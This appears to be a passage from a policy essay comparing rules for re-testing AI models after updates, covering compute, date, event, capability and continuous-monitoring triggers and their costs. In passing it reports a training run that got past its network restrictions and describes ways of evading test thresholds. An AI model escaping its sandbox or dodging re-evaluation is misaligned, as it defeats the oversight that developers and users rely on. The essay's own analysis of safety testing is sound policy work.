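Suppose expert red-teamers failed to break a model before an update, and the updated model matches the old one on an automated suite. This doesn't show that the experts would fail against the updated model too, because the suite uses ordinary test prompts, not skilled attacks. The developer would also need evidence that versions with matching results on the suite resist experts equally well.

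Reynolds recommends checking each link for differences in the object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Retraining always changes the object and often changes the conditions, because developers tend to release new weights with new tools or longer working times. In the audit, each claim gets its own status (supported, defeated or unresolved), and these are not combined into one score. After an update, a developer might mark a knowledge result as supported by a short retest, a refusal result as defeated by new failures, and a red-teaming result as unresolved.

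The old report also has to keep the result for each task, because matching average scores don't justify carrying over a claim about a particular kind of task. These requirements don't establish how much evidence is enough, but developers would have to state each assumption about the update separately in the system card, where readers could challenge it.

### Two updates that separate the rules

Two hypothetical updates show how differently the triggers work. The first adds 0.1% to a released model's training compute and does not change its abilities, but makes it comply with many more harmful requests. The second multiplies total training compute by six but hardly changes the model's abilities or behaviour.

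| Trigger | Small update, large change in behaviour | Large run, little change |
|---|---|---|
| Early compute intervals | No test | Test |
| Fixed date | Test when the date arrives | Test when the date arrives |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No test, because capability hasn't risen | Test if OpenAI releases it as a new frontier model |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | Unclear for a model already released | Review before staff use it |
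| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment, if the developer recognises the change as material | Lighter test, if the developer uses a compute trigger |
| EU one-third rule, for other companies | Not triggered | Triggered |
| California's "substantially modified" | Depends on the developer's definition | Depends on the developer's definition |
| Proposed capability trigger | Full re-evaluation, because refusals have changed | Not triggered |
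| Proposed component trigger | Not triggered by new weights alone | Not triggered by new weights alone |

The compute rules don't require a test after the dangerous update. They do require one after the large, harmless run if the developer measures effective compute by counting calculations. If the developer instead infers effective compute from the model's performance, as Anthropic's early policy did, a run that changed little may appear to have used little compute, and so may not trigger a test.

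The capability trigger handles both updates correctly, but only because someone has already run the safety prompts on the new weights. A rule to retest when behaviour has changed therefore needs a second rule about when to check for changes. The test after the large run was still worth doing, since nobody could have known beforehand that the run would change so little.

### What each approach costs

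Rules that require testing at fixed intervals are the easiest to enforce. An auditor can check a date without judging whether a change was material, and outside testers can book experts months ahead. A regular full test also catches the combined effect of changes that were each too small to trigger a test. The drawback is the delay between an update and the next test. If a developer updates a model every two weeks and its full suite takes a week, testing every update would take 26 weeks of work a year. Quarterly testing would take four weeks, but users would have a harmful update for about six weeks on average before the next test.

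Event triggers focus testing on cases where something has happened, but they can also interrupt work at a bad time. After a training run got past its network restrictions in September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A greater problem is that the company deciding whether an event counts is also the one whose work would be delayed. Setting a threshold in advance reduces the temptation to dismiss an event, although a developer could still split one large change into several updates that each stay below the threshold.

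Continuous testing shortens the wait most. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking results on fixed tests of known failures across model generations and deployments, as well as flags during training. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. OpenAI limits this extra computing with its own capability trigger. In August 2026, it required the monitoring for training and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra after determining that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

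Staff time is harder to limit. A nightly suite of 40 separate safety measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per run, would produce about 146 false alarms a year. Running the tests often also gives developers more opportunity to train towards them.

A developer can combine the approaches by running a light test on every update and the full suite only when the light test flags a problem. Suppose that two of the 26 updates in a year cause serious changes, and the light test flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The developer will then run four full suites a year on average, the same number as with quarterly testing, and will usually catch a serious change before release, but will still miss one about every two and a half years. A full suite triggered by a later update may then find the problem, but the timing is unpredictable. Adding a full test on a fixed date would limit how long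 the problem could go unexamined.
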